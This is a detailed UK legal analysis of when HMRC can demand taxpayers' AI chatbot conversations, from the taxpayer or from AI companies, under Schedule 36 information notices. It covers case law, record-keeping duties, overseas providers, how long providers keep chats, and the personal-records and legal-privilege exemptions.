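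In Apsley Way, HMRC asked for emails and notes of telephone calls, which are a close older equivalent of chats. A company registered in the British Virgin Islands had bought a London building for £5.85 million from another company with the same parent, and let it back to the seller. HMRC wanted to know who controlled the companies and whether they had dealt with each other on commercial terms. It asked for two years of correspondence that related or referred to the ownership of the group, to five named companies, or to "any trusts, trustees or trust companies". The company replied that none of this had any bearing on its tax.

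HMRC won on every item that the company had not already supplied. The tribunal worried that the item on trusts was extremely broad, but upheld it because it covered only correspondence and records of calls and meetings from the two years under enquiry. The tribunal also rejected the argument that HMRC had to suspect an underpayment, because suspicion matters for a closed year and these enquiries were open.

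On that reasoning, a demand for every AI conversation in one tax year that mentions the sale of a particular flat has a good chance of being upheld, because it is limited to one subject and one period. A demand for a person's whole chat history has no such limits and looks much more like what judges call a fishing expedition, a search through someone's papers in the hope of finding something. Apsley Way is also a poor guide to demands for private material, because it concerned the business correspondence of a company whose only business was letting one building.

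Two other decisions about private life had opposite outcomes. In Jenner v HMRC (2022), which Pinsent Masons summarises, the tribunal removed the parts of a notice that would have made a man give details of his personal spending. In Holmes and Knight v HMRC (2018), the tribunal let HMRC see two taxpayers' private bank statements. Ross Martin's *Information notice tribunal says yes to private bank records* mentions evidence that their declared income did not support the cash they were spending. HMRC had a specific discrepancy to investigate, and the private statements were an obvious place to look. An officer who wants the private part of a chat will probably need a similarly specific reason.

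A notice also fails if it is too vague. In Couldwell, HMRC was checking whether a company's directors had benefited from its cars and fuel, and it demanded "the miles travelled and the total amounts paid to the individuals". The First-tier Tribunal could not tell which miles, payments or individuals HMRC meant. It set the demand aside because it was too vague even to rewrite. A request for "your AI records" would have the same defect. This protection is limited, because HMRC can usually send a more specific notice.

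### Whether a chat is a statutory record

Paragraph 62 of Schedule 36 defines statutory records as whatever tax law requires a person to keep and preserve, so readers have to consult other Acts to find out which records count. *Taxpayer information notices*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, is therefore nearly right to complain that the law does not say what statutory records are.

Section 12B of the Taxes Management Act 1970 sets out the main duty for individuals, who must keep the records needed to make a correct and complete return. *What to Expect When HMRC Issues an Information Notice* (McLaughlin, 2025) explains that a self-employed person's records must cover all receipts and expenditure and "the matters in respect of which" they take place. Letting property counts as a trade for this purpose. McLaughlin also reports a 2021 tribunal decision that the statutory records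 of a rental business included details of rent and expenditure, and could include the dates of buying and selling a property. Business bank statements are usually statutory records too, as they were for the cleaning company in *New Way Cleaning Ltd (TC5769)* (Taxation, 2017).

The case for treating a chat as a statutory record rests on the wide reading in Couldwell, where the First-tier Tribunal held that a company must keep everything "necessary to establish, without doubt, that a return is accurate". This included cheque book stubs, because the company had shown no other system for checking that its bank had recorded payments properly. By the same reasoning, a chat might be a statutory record if it contains the only working behind a figure. For example, a photographer might claim 70% of her phone bill as a business cost. If she worked out that share by discussing her calls with a chatbot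 and wrote nothing down elsewhere, the chat would be the only support for her claim.

The argument against making taxpayers keep chats that contain their calculations is that the source documents are enough. Anyone with the contracts, invoices and bank statements can redo the calculations. Couldwell was mostly about records of transactions, and the company's duty came from a different Act. The tribunal took a much narrower view in Newton v HMRC, a case about an individual. RPC's *Newton* (2018) gives the judge's two reasons, which were that a taxpayer cannot appeal against a demand for statutory records and that the penalties for failing to keep them are substantial. The judge also thought that information is a statutory record under section 12B only if it is in a document or comes from one, so a list that nobody has made is not a statutory record. None of this was strictly needed to decide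 the case, because HMRC had already lost on another ground.

Whether a chat counts as a statutory record probably depends on whether it records a fact or only a calculation. If the photographer tells the chatbot every Friday how far she has driven for work, and keeps no other log, the chat is her mileage log and she should have to keep it. If she pastes in twelve monthly totals from her bank statements and asks for the sum, the statements are the records. The 70% figure is closer to the mileage, because her description of her calls is recorded nowhere else. Since Schedule 36 counts part of a document as a document, one passage can be a statutory record while the rest of the conversation is not.

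A trader registered for VAT is in a weaker position because she must keep her "business and accounting records". The tribunal in Couldwell remarked in passing that this seems to mean all such records that a trader actually keeps, so a chat in which she does her accounts could well qualify. The companies in Qubic argued that VAT rules are irrelevant when HMRC is checking a company tax return.

HMRC can demand a chat even if it is not a statutory record. In Joshy Mathew's case, most of the documents HMRC wanted were not statutory records, but he still had to produce them, according to Tax Journal's *What are statutory records?* (2015). If a chat is not a statutory record, the taxpayer has the right to a hearing at which HMRC must justify the demand. HMRC can't remove that right just by calling the chat a statutory record, because the tribunal will decide whether it is one before striking out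 an appeal.

### Keeping and deleting chats

A self-employed person or landlord must keep statutory records until five years after the 31 January that follows the tax year. Most other people must keep them until one year after that date. For 2024/25, the periods end on 31 January 2031 and 31 January 2027, but an open enquiry can extend them. Failing to keep the records carries a separate penalty under the 1970 Act, also of up to £3,000. When the period ends, the records stop being statutory. RPC explains that in Newton, HMRC had not shown that the taxpayer ran a business, so the shorter period applied and had already ended.

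A chatbot account may save a user's history for only a few months, so it is a bad place to keep anything for five years. Section 12B lets people preserve the information in a record by any means, so the photographer could copy her mileage into a spreadsheet, add a note on how she reached 70%, and delete the conversation.

Taxpayers don't have to keep a chat that is not a statutory record, and deleting it before HMRC shows any interest breaks no rule in Schedule 36. But HMRC may charge a penalty if a person conceals or destroys documents it has "required or requested", according to its *CH20200*. Pinsent Masons says the rule also covers a document if HMRC has told the taxpayer that a notice for it is likely. If the tribunal approved the notice, concealing or destroying the document is a criminal offence.

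The position is less clear when a chatbot deletes conversations automatically. A taxpayer who does nothing may not count as having destroyed the chat, but if she has received a letter from HMRC and still lets the chat be deleted, she will struggle to explain why. She can avoid this dispute by exporting the chat before the deletion date.

### A landlord's disputed gain

Suppose a landlord sells a flat in October 2024 for £246,000. She bought it for £182,000 and paid £6,000 in fees, which leaves a gain of £58,000. In January 2026 she asks a chatbot to work out the gain and tells it she also spent £17,000 on the kitchen and bathroom. The chatbot deducts this as well, and she reports a gain of £41,000. In the same conversation she writes about her divorce and an illness.

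HMRC opens an enquiry in November 2026. The officer thinks the £17,000 was spent on repairs. A landlord deducts repairs from rental income, and only improvements reduce the gain. The disputed tax is £4,080, at the 24% rate that higher-rate taxpayers pay on such a sale.

The officer writes informally to ask for the purchase and sale papers, the builder's invoice and an explanation of the gain. Real cases start this way too. In Al-Jibouri (available on BAILII, a free database of judgments), HMRC noticed that a man had sold a flat he used to let and opened an enquiry. After an informal request got no reply, HMRC sent a notice. His accountants then replied that he had not known he needed to calculate a gain.

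The landlord does reply and sends the papers, but the invoice reads only "works to kitchen and bathroom", and she explains that a chatbot did the calculation. The officer asks for the conversation. She refuses because of the other things in it, and in February 2027 she receives a taxpayer notice. The enquiry is open, so paragraph 21 does not bar the notice. By early March she has appealed against the demand for the chat.

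HMRC might answer that she has no right of appeal, because her description of the work to the chatbot is the only record of what the £17,000 was for. That argument is plausible for the passage containing the description, but hopeless for the rest of the chat. Even for that passage, removing the right of appeal would make little practical difference, since HMRC can probably show that it reasonably requires the description anyway.

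The outcome of the appeal depends on what the officer asked for. A demand for the calculation and the figures behind it would almost certainly succeed, because HMRC can't check £41,000 without knowing how she reached it. One decision might help her. In *Mahmood v Revenue & Customs* (2018), the First-tier Tribunal upheld most of a notice but removed the requirement to provide a capital gains tax computation. But her calculation already exists, and asking for it is easier to justify than making someone produce a new one.

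A demand for every passage about the flat would probably succeed too, even if she objected that the builder is a better witness to the work and that HMRC can decide the point without her chat. The invoice is vague, she described the work before any dispute began, and her questions may show how carefully she checked the deduction. The burden on her is also small, because the officer wants only parts of one conversation.

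The position is different if HMRC demands the whole conversation. The officer would say that he can't rely on the taxpayer to choose the relevant parts, and would cite the broad demands in Apsley Way. She would cite Jenner. The closest case on the facts is probably Smith v Revenue and Customs (2015), which McLaughlin describes. A landlord had used the same bank and credit card accounts for his rental business and his private life, and the tribunal made him produce the statements with the personal information left out. A judge could treat a mixed conversation the same way, whether or not an exemption for personal records applies.

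The divorce may be partly relevant. If her husband transferred his half of the flat to her when they separated, the date and terms of the transfer could affect the gain, and HMRC could reasonably ask for the sentences about it. It would not need her account of the marriage or anything about the illness.

The tribunal would most likely vary the notice to require only the passages about buying, improving and selling the flat, including any transfer from her husband, and let her remove the rest. She could have offered HMRC much the same thing at the start by sending an edited export and saying that she had removed the personal passages.

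## When HMRC can demand chats from an AI company

HMRC can already ask an AI company for a taxpayer's chats. It would use a third-party notice, an information notice sent to someone other than the person whose tax HMRC is checking, and would need the taxpayer's agreement or the tribunal's approval. The power is in paragraph 2 of *Finance Act 2008, Schedule 36*, which the July draft does not amend. The headline of IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat Records* (2026) was therefore correct, but a photo caption with the words "could soon face demands" wrongly suggested that the power was new. HMRC's main practical difficulty is that most of the companies are abroad, where a third-party notice may not bind them.

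### Possession or power

An information notice only requires people to produce documents in their "possession or power". This covers documents they have and documents they can get. Tribunals interpret "power" broadly.

The leading case is the Upper Tribunal's 2021 decision in *HMRC v Sukhdev Mattu*. HMRC was investigating a businessman's connection with an offshore trust and wanted the trust deed, the accounts, his correspondence with the trustees and details of his dealings with them. His accountants replied that he held none of this and that HMRC should write to a contact in Geneva. HMRC charged him £9,480 in daily penalties and asked the Upper Tribunal to impose a further penalty.

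The judges held that power over a document can be practical as well as legal. They adopted the reasoning in an earlier case, Parissis, that a document is in a person's power if they can obtain it "by influence or otherwise, and without great expense". This applies even if the holder could lawfully refuse to hand it over. The stricter rule for disclosure in ordinary litigation requires an enforceable legal right that does not depend on anyone's consent.

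HMRC first has to show that the person probably has the document or can get it. The person then has to show otherwise. In the First-tier Tribunal's *One Call Insurance Services Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), both sides accepted that the person must show they seriously tried to get the document. The Upper Tribunal cited a case in which it was not enough to make one request and not follow up when it was refused. Mattu had no real evidence that he had tried, although the trustee had sent him papers when he needed them. The judges also saw no reason he could not search his own emails.

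A chat in the user's account is much like those emails. The user can log in and export it, so it is in their power even if the only copy is on a server in another country.

Deleted chats are a harder case. Suppose the landlord with the disputed gain had deleted her conversation shortly before HMRC first wrote to her, and the AI company still had a log of it. She no longer possesses the chat, but data protection law gives her a right to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, normally free and within a month. That right should cover much of what she typed, so a tribunal could expect her to ask the company for it and to follow up if she got no answer. She would have done enough if the company replied that the log was gone or that it could not link the log to her. The log might well disappear while she waited, since companies often erase deleted chats after about 30 days.

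For a chat in an employer's account, it matters whose tax HMRC is checking. If a bookkeeper uses her firm's ChatGPT workspace to prepare the firm's accounts, the chat is in the firm's power, because the firm controls the workspace and can tell her to export it. If she used her personal account instead, the firm has no access to the chat, but under the Mattu test it would probably still have to ask her for it.

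If HMRC is instead checking the bookkeeper's own tax, perhaps because she asked the firm's chatbot about a flat she lets, she has practical power over the conversation while she can log in. The firm's rules may forbid her to copy it, which might be a reason for HMRC to approach the firm. Once she has left the firm, she would have to ask it for a copy, and a refusal could well be final.

HMRC sometimes loses on this test. *Tribunal allows taxpayer's appeal against information notice* (Singh, 2024) describes the case of Surat Singh Sangha, whose property income and directorships HMRC was checking. The First-tier Tribunal set aside or changed every item in the notice because HMRC did not reasonably require it or it was not in Sangha's possession or power.

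### How a third-party notice works

An AI company that still has the landlord's log clearly possesses it. If the company is in the UK, HMRC would proceed as follows:

1. An officer asks the landlord to agree to the notice. If she agrees, HMRC can send it without going to the tribunal.
2. If she refuses, or HMRC prefers not to ask her, a senior "authorised" officer has to make or agree to an application to the tribunal.
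3. HMRC tells the company what it wants and gives it a reasonable opportunity to comment. The comments go to the officer, who gives the tribunal a summary.
4. HMRC sends the landlord a summary of its reasons for wanting the chat. According to HMRC's *CH225430*, it must do this before it applies.
5. The tribunal decides whether the officer is justified in giving the notice.
6. HMRC sends the company the notice, which names the landlord and states that the tribunal has approved it.

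As with a taxpayer notice, the tribunal can let HMRC skip the advance warning or the summary for the landlord if either might put the tax at risk. HMRC's *CH24160* also mentions an exception to the rule about naming the taxpayer, but it is of little use with a chatbot because the company needs a name, an email address or something similar to find the right account.

The rule against destroying documents after a warning applies to the company as well as to taxpayers, so it should stop any automatic deletion of the log. HMRC therefore has a good reason to send the warning letter early if it thinks a chat is about to be deleted.

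The tribunal usually considers these applications in private, without direct submissions from the landlord or the company, according to HSF Kramer's *Kandore information notices and the limits of open justice* (2021). Taxpayers under investigation tried to change this in the Kandore case, where HMRC wanted information from many directors, shareholders and others. Ross Martin's *Third party information notice hearing must remain private* reports that the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal had no power to let the taxpayers take part.

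This is a serious weakness when the document is a chat. The tribunal must receive a summary of the company's comments, but the Schedule does not require a summary of the taxpayer's. The landlord could write to the officer about the parts of the chat that cover her divorce and illness, and a fair officer would pass this on. The company could raise them too, but it may have little reason to read the chat closely. Otherwise it is up to the judge to ask what else the chat contains.

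The courts have upheld this procedure. In R (Derrin Brother Properties) v First-tier Tribunal (2016), the Australian Tax Office suspected that people in Australia had avoided large amounts of tax through UK companies. At its request, HMRC sought papers from the accountants Lubbock Fine and three banks. Tax Journal's *Third party notices and representations* explains that HMRC sent all four "precursor letters", the advance warning in step 3, before the tribunal approved the notices. The UK companies challenged the notices and lost in both the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal accepted that HMRC need not give the recipients its reasons, and that the tribunal's scrutiny was the main safeguard at this early stage of an investigation.

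The AI company cannot appeal against a notice that the tribunal has approved. If the landlord agreed to the notice and HMRC did not go to the tribunal, the company can appeal only on the ground that complying would be unduly onerous, which is unlikely when it has to find just one customer's conversation. It cannot appeal at all against a requirement to produce the landlord's statutory records. The landlord cannot appeal in either case and can only seek judicial review.

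She therefore has fewer rights against a notice sent to the company than against one sent to her, which she could normally appeal against. That might tempt an officer to go straight to the company, but the tribunal has to be satisfied that the notice is justified, and a judge would probably ask why HMRC had not tried to get the chat from her, since it is in her own account.

HMRC also can't use a third-party notice to search everyone's chats. To have an AI company find all the customers who had asked how to hide rental income, HMRC would need a notice under paragraph 5 of the Schedule, which covers people whose identity it does not know. The tribunal must approve that notice too, and HMRC must show reasonable grounds to believe that people in the group may have broken tax law, with serious consequences for the tax due. Asking a chatbot a question is weak evidence of that, since students,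 journalists and worried landlords ask the same things.

### Banks, cryptoasset firms and AI companies

Since 2021, when Parliament created the financial institution notice, HMRC has been able to obtain a named customer's records from a bank without tribunal approval. The July draft would extend this notice to cryptoasset service providers but not to AI companies, for which HMRC would normally have to use the slower procedure.

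| | Third-party notice | Financial institution notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Anyone who may hold relevant information, including an AI company | Financial institutions and, under the draft, cryptoasset service providers |
| Who approves it | The taxpayer or the tribunal | An authorised HMRC officer |
| Right to comment beforehand | Yes, if HMRC applies to the tribunal, unless the tribunal dispenses with it | No |
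| Recipient's right of appeal | Only if the tribunal has not approved the notice, and only because it is unduly onerous | None |

However, the draft may include some AI companies by accident. It defines a cryptoasset service provider as anyone "who provides services relating to cryptoassets". A company whose chatbot calculates a customer's gains on bitcoin, or whose agent buys bitcoin for them, arguably meets this definition. On a literal reading, HMRC could then send that company a financial institution notice without going to the tribunal, perhaps even for a conversation unrelated to cryptoassets.

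A tribunal would probably reject this reading if the company challenged a penalty. HMRC justifies the extension, in *Clause 1* and the notes that follow it, by the growing role of these providers in financial activity "alongside traditional financial institutions". That hardly describes a general chatbot. But the wording is too loose, and ICAEW asked for a definition that excludes purely advisory or informational services. This would protect a chatbot that only answers questions, though perhaps not an agent that trades.

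The clause on identifying details could affect AI companies more directly. HMRC can already make a business identify a customer if HMRC has, for example, an account number but no name. It can obtain only the customer's name, last known address and date of birth, but the draft would add any other information that identifies the person. An officer who found an unfamiliar account reference on a printed chat could use this power without the tribunal's approval to learn whose account it was, but could not use it to obtain the conversation.

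### What developers would have to do

A third-party notice obtains a record, but an officer may need the developer's help to understand it, which the new section 114 would require.

For the landlord's chat, an AI company might have to explain what the codes in its log mean, which version of the model answered her, and whether the £41,000 came from a calculator built into the chatbot or was text that the model generated. These are modest requests. HMRC might also want to run her prompts again, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a new answer would not prove what she saw in January 2026, as the log does. If the company had since withdrawn that version of the model, it could fairly argue that bringing it back went beyond reasonable assistance.

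The duty should be easier to meet for a maker of conventional tax software, which can find a rule such as the 60% for phone bills in its code and explain it. Ingham reported that the reforms are meant to cover records managed by third-party software providers, and the clause fits these companies more naturally.

Many such products now include a chatbot that runs on another company's model. Suppose a British bookkeeping company offers an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The bookkeeping company has the customer's name, accounts and conversation. OpenAI may have a short-lived log of the conversation, but might know only that the request came from the bookkeeping company. Both companies "created, developed or produced" part of what the customer used, so both might have to help. HMRC would surely start with the bookkeeping company, which is easier to reach and knows who the customer is.

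The duty to help does not increase what a developer must produce. If a business runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer never receives the conversations, so it has none to hand over.

### AI companies abroad

Most UK users of the four best-known chatbots have a contract with a company outside the UK. Under the consumer terms in use in 2025, that company was American for ChatGPT and Gemini, and Irish for Claude and Copilot. The companies revise these terms often, so anyone dealing with a notice should check the version that applied when the chat took place. Another company in the same group may store the data, so the contract alone does not show who holds it.

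HMRC can send a notice to a taxpayer who lives abroad. Tony Jimenez, a British citizen living in Dubai, disagreed with HMRC about whether he had stopped being resident in the UK. RPC's *Jimenez* (2019) explains that in May 2016 HMRC sent a notice to his address in Dubai, asking about his bank accounts and every trip he had made to the UK from 2004 to 2013. The High Court held that Schedule 36 did not apply outside the UK. The Court of Appeal reversed this in R (Jimenez) v First-tier Tribunal (2019), holding that international law does not stop HMRC from requiring a person in another country to provide information about his own UK tax. A landlord who has moved to Spain therefore can't refuse to export a chat just because she lives there.

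An AI company is in a different position, because the tax in question is someone else's. A Supreme Court decision on another statute gives it a strong argument. In R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office (2021), the Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of an American engineering company. When an executive of the parent came to London for a meeting, an investigator handed her a notice demanding documents the parent held in the United States. The parent had no business of its own in the UK. The Court unanimously held that the Office's power to demand documents did not extend to those a foreign company held abroad. It started from the presumption that Parliament does not normally legislate for what foreigners do in other countries, and noted that the UK had agreed procedures for requesting evidence from other governments.

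Neither decision settles whether HMRC can send a third-party notice to OpenAI in San Francisco. HMRC could argue that its powers over taxpayers and third parties are in the same Schedule and use similar words, and that Jimenez shows the Schedule can apply abroad. It could add that KBR was different because refusing the Serious Fraud Office is a crime, while refusing an information notice leads to a civil penalty, and because KBR's parent company did no business in the UK, while OpenAI sells subscriptions to people there.

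OpenAI could reply that Jimenez was about a man's own tax affairs, and that HMRC has an agreed procedure for getting evidence from abroad. RPC's *Jiminez*, about the High Court stage of the case, notes that the judgment left room to treat taxpayer notices differently from other notices. OpenAI's argument seems stronger at present, at least for a company with no UK office. The same uncertainty applies to the developers' duty to assist, since *Draft Finance Bill Measures* does not extend section 114 to people abroad.

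HMRC might instead send the notice to an AI company's British subsidiary. A notice to a UK company is lawful, but the subsidiary must have the chat in its possession or power. A London research or sales office may have no access to customers' conversations. Under the broad test in Mattu, HMRC could argue that the subsidiary need only ask its parent for the chat. The parent would probably refuse to protect its customers, and the subsidiary could then show that it had made a serious attempt to get the chat.

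Even a valid notice would be difficult to enforce. The standard penalties come to at most about £22,000 a year, which is trivial for a large AI company, and foreign courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's tax penalties. A company might also have a legal reason to refuse, as well as a commercial one, because American law restricts what some online services may disclose about their customers' communications. It is unsettled how far those restrictions cover chatbots.

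The safer route is exchange of information, in which one country's tax authority asks another's to obtain the evidence under its own law. In the Derrin case, Australia made such a request to HMRC under the two countries' tax treaty, and HMRC used its own powers to fulfil it (Craggs, 2016, *Court of Appeal confirms validity of third party information notices*). HMRC could similarly ask the American or Irish tax authority to obtain evidence from an AI company. This takes time and effort for both governments, so HMRC might do it in a large avoidance case but is unlikely to do it over a landlord's £4,080.

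### What AI companies keep and disclose

HMRC can obtain only what the company still has. The companies' published policies for consumer accounts in 2025 were broadly as follows. Business accounts often have different rules, which the employer can set.

| Service | Saved chats | After deletion, and other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Normally erased within 30 days |
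| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Normally erased within 30 days; longer for conversations flagged for misuse |
| Copilot | 18 months | The user can delete them sooner |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen, stored separately from the account |

These periods have exceptions for legal and security reasons. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because the New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case. For several months, users could not rely on OpenAI to erase deleted chats after the usual 30 days.

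The companies also have policies on government requests. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to disclose the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or equivalent, and to require less for basic account details. A third-party notice is a civil demand, and even one approved by the tribunal is not obviously equivalent to a warrant. OpenAI would quite possibly refuse it and tell HMRC to use the treaty.

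OpenAI reported fewer than 200 requests for user data from governments worldwide in the first half of 2025, but did not show how many came from tax authorities. The total has probably risen since, as more people use chatbots and more investigators think to ask for their records. Google and Microsoft published figures for their services as a whole, so it is hard to tell how many requests involved chatbots.

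The retention periods also limit how useful an AI company would be to HMRC in an ordinary tax check. The landlord used the chatbot in January 2026, and HMRC opened its enquiry that November. If she had deleted the conversation in February, the company would normally have erased it long before HMRC asked. If she had kept it, she could export it herself, and HMRC would have little need to ask the company for it.

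HMRC would gain most from demanding chats from an AI company when the taxpayer still has the chat but accepts the penalties rather than produce it, or when HMRC suspects that she has edited the transcript. In the second case, the company's copy would show what she removed or changed.

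## Chats that are personal or contain legal or tax advice

Some parts of a chat are exempt from an information notice even if HMRC reasonably requires them. Schedule 36 exempts records about health and welfare, legally privileged material, information about a pending tax appeal, and certain papers of tax advisers and auditors. It also exempts journalistic material, which would help a reporter who had discussed her sources with a chatbot. Each exemption has its own conditions, so a taxpayer who doesn't qualify for one may still qualify for another.

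| Exemption | Needs a lawyer? | Needs confidentiality? | Protects the taxpayer's own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | No | No | Yes |
| Legal advice privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Litigation privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pending tax appeal | No | No | Yes, until the appeal ends |
| Tax advisers' and auditors' papers | No | No | No |

### Personal records

Under paragraph 19 of Schedule 36 to the *Finance Act 2008*, HMRC cannot demand "personal records" or the information in them. The term comes from police law. Section 12 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in *Part II Powers of Entry, Search and Seizure*, defines personal records as records about an identifiable individual, living or dead, that relate to

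- the person's physical or mental health;
- spiritual counselling or assistance;
- counselling or assistance for the person's welfare, if it comes from a voluntary organisation, or from someone whose job, office or court-ordered duties make them responsible for it.

The term "personal record" is much narrower than what people usually mean by "private". Affairs, family quarrels and spending are private, but a record of them is a personal record only if it also concerns health or counselling. In *CH22180*, HMRC tells its officers that the term is "more limited than it sounds".

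A taxpayer has a good claim to the exemption for a conversation about illness. The health part of the definition does not require a doctor's involvement, so her own account of her depression can qualify even if she gave it only to a chatbot. She also does not have to show that the conversation was confidential. Police Professional's *Excluded material* explains that a related police rule covers personal records only if someone acquired or created them through work or an office and holds them in confidence. Schedule 36 uses the same definition of personal records without those conditions. The record must identify her, which an export from a named account should do.

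Conversations about other troubles mostly fall outside the definition. People with legal problems are turning to chatbots for emotional support (Hilborne, 2026). If the landlord with the disputed gain asked a chatbot for comfort about her divorce, she got something like counselling, but not from a voluntary organisation or a responsible individual. The same conversation might qualify if a relationship charity ran the chatbot, since the charity is a voluntary organisation. The spiritual category has no condition about who gives the help, so on a literal reading it would cover a chatbot's advice on prayer. However, a tribunal could decide that counselling requires a human.

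HMRC's summary for its officers leaves out the condition about who provides welfare support. A taxpayer could quote that summary in a letter to an officer, but a tribunal would apply the Act.

If a conversation contains exempt personal information, HMRC can still require the conversation with that information omitted. Suppose someone types that she spent £6,000 on a walk-in shower because of her arthritis. HMRC may demand the cost and the description of the work, but she may remove the mention of her arthritis. She may leave it in if it helps her, for example to explain why her return was late. According to HMRC's *CH22200*, officers should ask for documents that may contain welfare information only if there is "no other effective way" to complete the check.

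Information about other people's health can also count as personal. In Long v HMRC, summarised by Ross Martin, HMRC sought a doctor's diaries, which contained patients' names, phone numbers and some clinical details. The First-tier Tribunal held that she did not have to disclose them. HMRC's position in *CH207326* is that an appointment diary which merely names patients is not a medical record. A doctor who pasted her diary into a chatbot to add up her private fees would therefore have a stronger case for withholding the treatment details than the list of appointments.

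### Asking a chatbot about the law

Paragraph 23 protects information and documents covered by legal professional privilege, which has two forms. According to HMRC's *CH22244*, legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to give or obtain legal advice. Litigation privilege covers documents whose dominant purpose is actual or contemplated litigation. Both belong to the client, and only the client can waive them.

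The main obstacle to chatbot users claiming legal advice privilege is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Prudential plc and another) v Special Commissioner* (2013). A tax inspector had demanded documents about a tax avoidance scheme from the insurance company Prudential, which refused to produce those containing legal advice from its accountants. Prudential lost by five votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reported. According to Gamble's *UK Supreme Court denies extension of legal advice privilege to tax accountants*, all the judges agreed that there was no principled basis for distinguishing between lawyers and accountants, since both might give the same advice on the same facts. The majority still refused to extend the privilege because, according to the court's press summary, quoted in Tax Journal, it is "universally believed" to cover only advice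 from the legal profession. The majority thought any extension was a matter for Parliament.

The argument that a chatbot's legal advice is unprotected follows from this:

1. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a member of the legal profession.
2. A chatbot is not a member of the legal profession.
3. Since Prudential, the courts will not extend the privilege to advice from anyone else, however good it is.
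4. A taxpayer's question to a chatbot about tax law, and the answer, are therefore not privileged as legal advice.

Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, made the best case against the third premise in his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He had asked the public version of ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder for breaking his window. It explained negligence, contract, possible remedies and the small claims track, then asked for more details to give a more precise view. Birss thought this was the same as an exchange between a new client and a lawyer. He also recalled that the privilege exists partly because the law can fairly treat ignorance as no excuse only if everyone can find out what the law is. Most people can't afford to ask a solicitor about a £4,080 tax bill, and a chatbot may be the only adviser they have.

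This is a good argument for changing the law, but Prudential made an equally good one and lost. Birss took no position on whether the courts should extend the privilege, but said anyone who wanted them to would have to confront the issues in Prudential's case. The First-tier Tribunal has to follow the Supreme Court in any event. Moreover, an accountant can owe a client professional duties, which a chatbot cannot.

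Another reply is that a chatbot, though not a lawyer, is a writing tool. If a taxpayer uses one to draft a letter to her solicitor, the letter is a communication with a lawyer, and English law can protect drafts as well. This argument applies only when there is a solicitor to write to, so it doesn't help someone who asks ChatGPT whether a new kitchen counts as an improvement and acts on the answer.

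Her better protection may be that HMRC has little use for the answer. HMRC's *CH22264* tells officers that tax advice is rarely relevant to working out someone's tax, although it can be valuable in avoidance cases, for instance where the law depends on the purpose of a transaction. But HMRC does not count calculations as tax advice. If the chatbot explained the rules on improvements and then worked out her gain, an officer would want the calculation much more than the explanation.

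### Preparing an appeal with a chatbot

A taxpayer who uses a chatbot to prepare an appeal is in a much stronger position, because litigation privilege does not require a lawyer. The law firm HSF Kramer cites the Court of Appeal's 2024 decision in Al Sadeq v Dechert for this in an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal briefings. Even in Prudential, the High Court judge who first heard the case accepted that litigation privilege could cover documents an accountant created while preparing tax litigation, according to another Mondaq commentary.

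Litigation privilege requires that litigation exists or is reasonably in prospect when the document is created, and a routine enquiry is not usually enough. DAC Beachcroft explains that litigation privilege did not arise in Wiseman v HMRC, another dispute about paragraph 23, because of when the documents were created. If the landlord had asked a chatbot in January how to calculate her gain, a dispute the following year would not make that conversation privileged.

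Paragraph 19 also exempts information about the conduct of a pending tax appeal, whether or not the information is confidential. According to McGhee and Glukhikh in *Tax investigations and enquiries navigating a disclosure strategy*, this includes an appeal against an information notice. A taxpayer who drafts her arguments in a free ChatGPT account can therefore withhold them from HMRC even if a judge thinks the account is not confidential enough for privilege. But the exemption applies only while the appeal is pending, whereas privilege normally continues after a case has ended. It also covers only how she conducts the appeal, not the original calculation that the appeal is about.

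Judges increasingly see this kind of preparation. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the High Court let successful litigants without a lawyer recover the £1,488 cost of a subscription to an AI legal research tool. The ruling was about costs and did not settle any question of privilege, but it weakens the argument that a chatbot has no proper place in preparing a case.

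### Pasting in a solicitor's letter

Hilborne also found people using chatbots to check the service they get from their lawyers, which gives them a reason to paste in a solicitor's letter. Suppose a taxpayer asks a chatbot to explain in plain English a letter of advice about whether she was resident in the UK. The letter was privileged when she received it, but privilege requires confidentiality, and HMRC could argue that she gave that up by sharing the letter with the chatbot.

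The strongest English authority in HMRC's favour is the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration decision in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. Tahir Mohammed, a legal adviser, had cited a case that did not exist. He told the judges that he had also used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise Home Office decision letters. The judges observed that putting such material into an "open source" AI tool such as ChatGPT places it "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. They contrasted ChatGPT with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

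The judges did not have to decide whether any client had lost privilege, because the hearing was about lawyers' conduct and nobody was asking for the documents. Their remark would not bind the High Court. ChatGPT is not open source in the usual sense, and typing text into it does not publish that text on the internet. Law Gazette takes the judges to mean the freely accessible version of ChatGPT, as opposed to a private installation of Copilot. That reading makes better sense of the distinction, but Copilot also has a consumer version, so a product's name alone doesn't establish whether it is confidential.

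The remark also conflicts with the rule that only a client can waive privilege. A solicitor who uploads a client's letter without permission may breach a duty to the client and damage the letter's confidentiality, but the client has not chosen to waive privilege. A taxpayer who pastes in her own letter can't make that argument.

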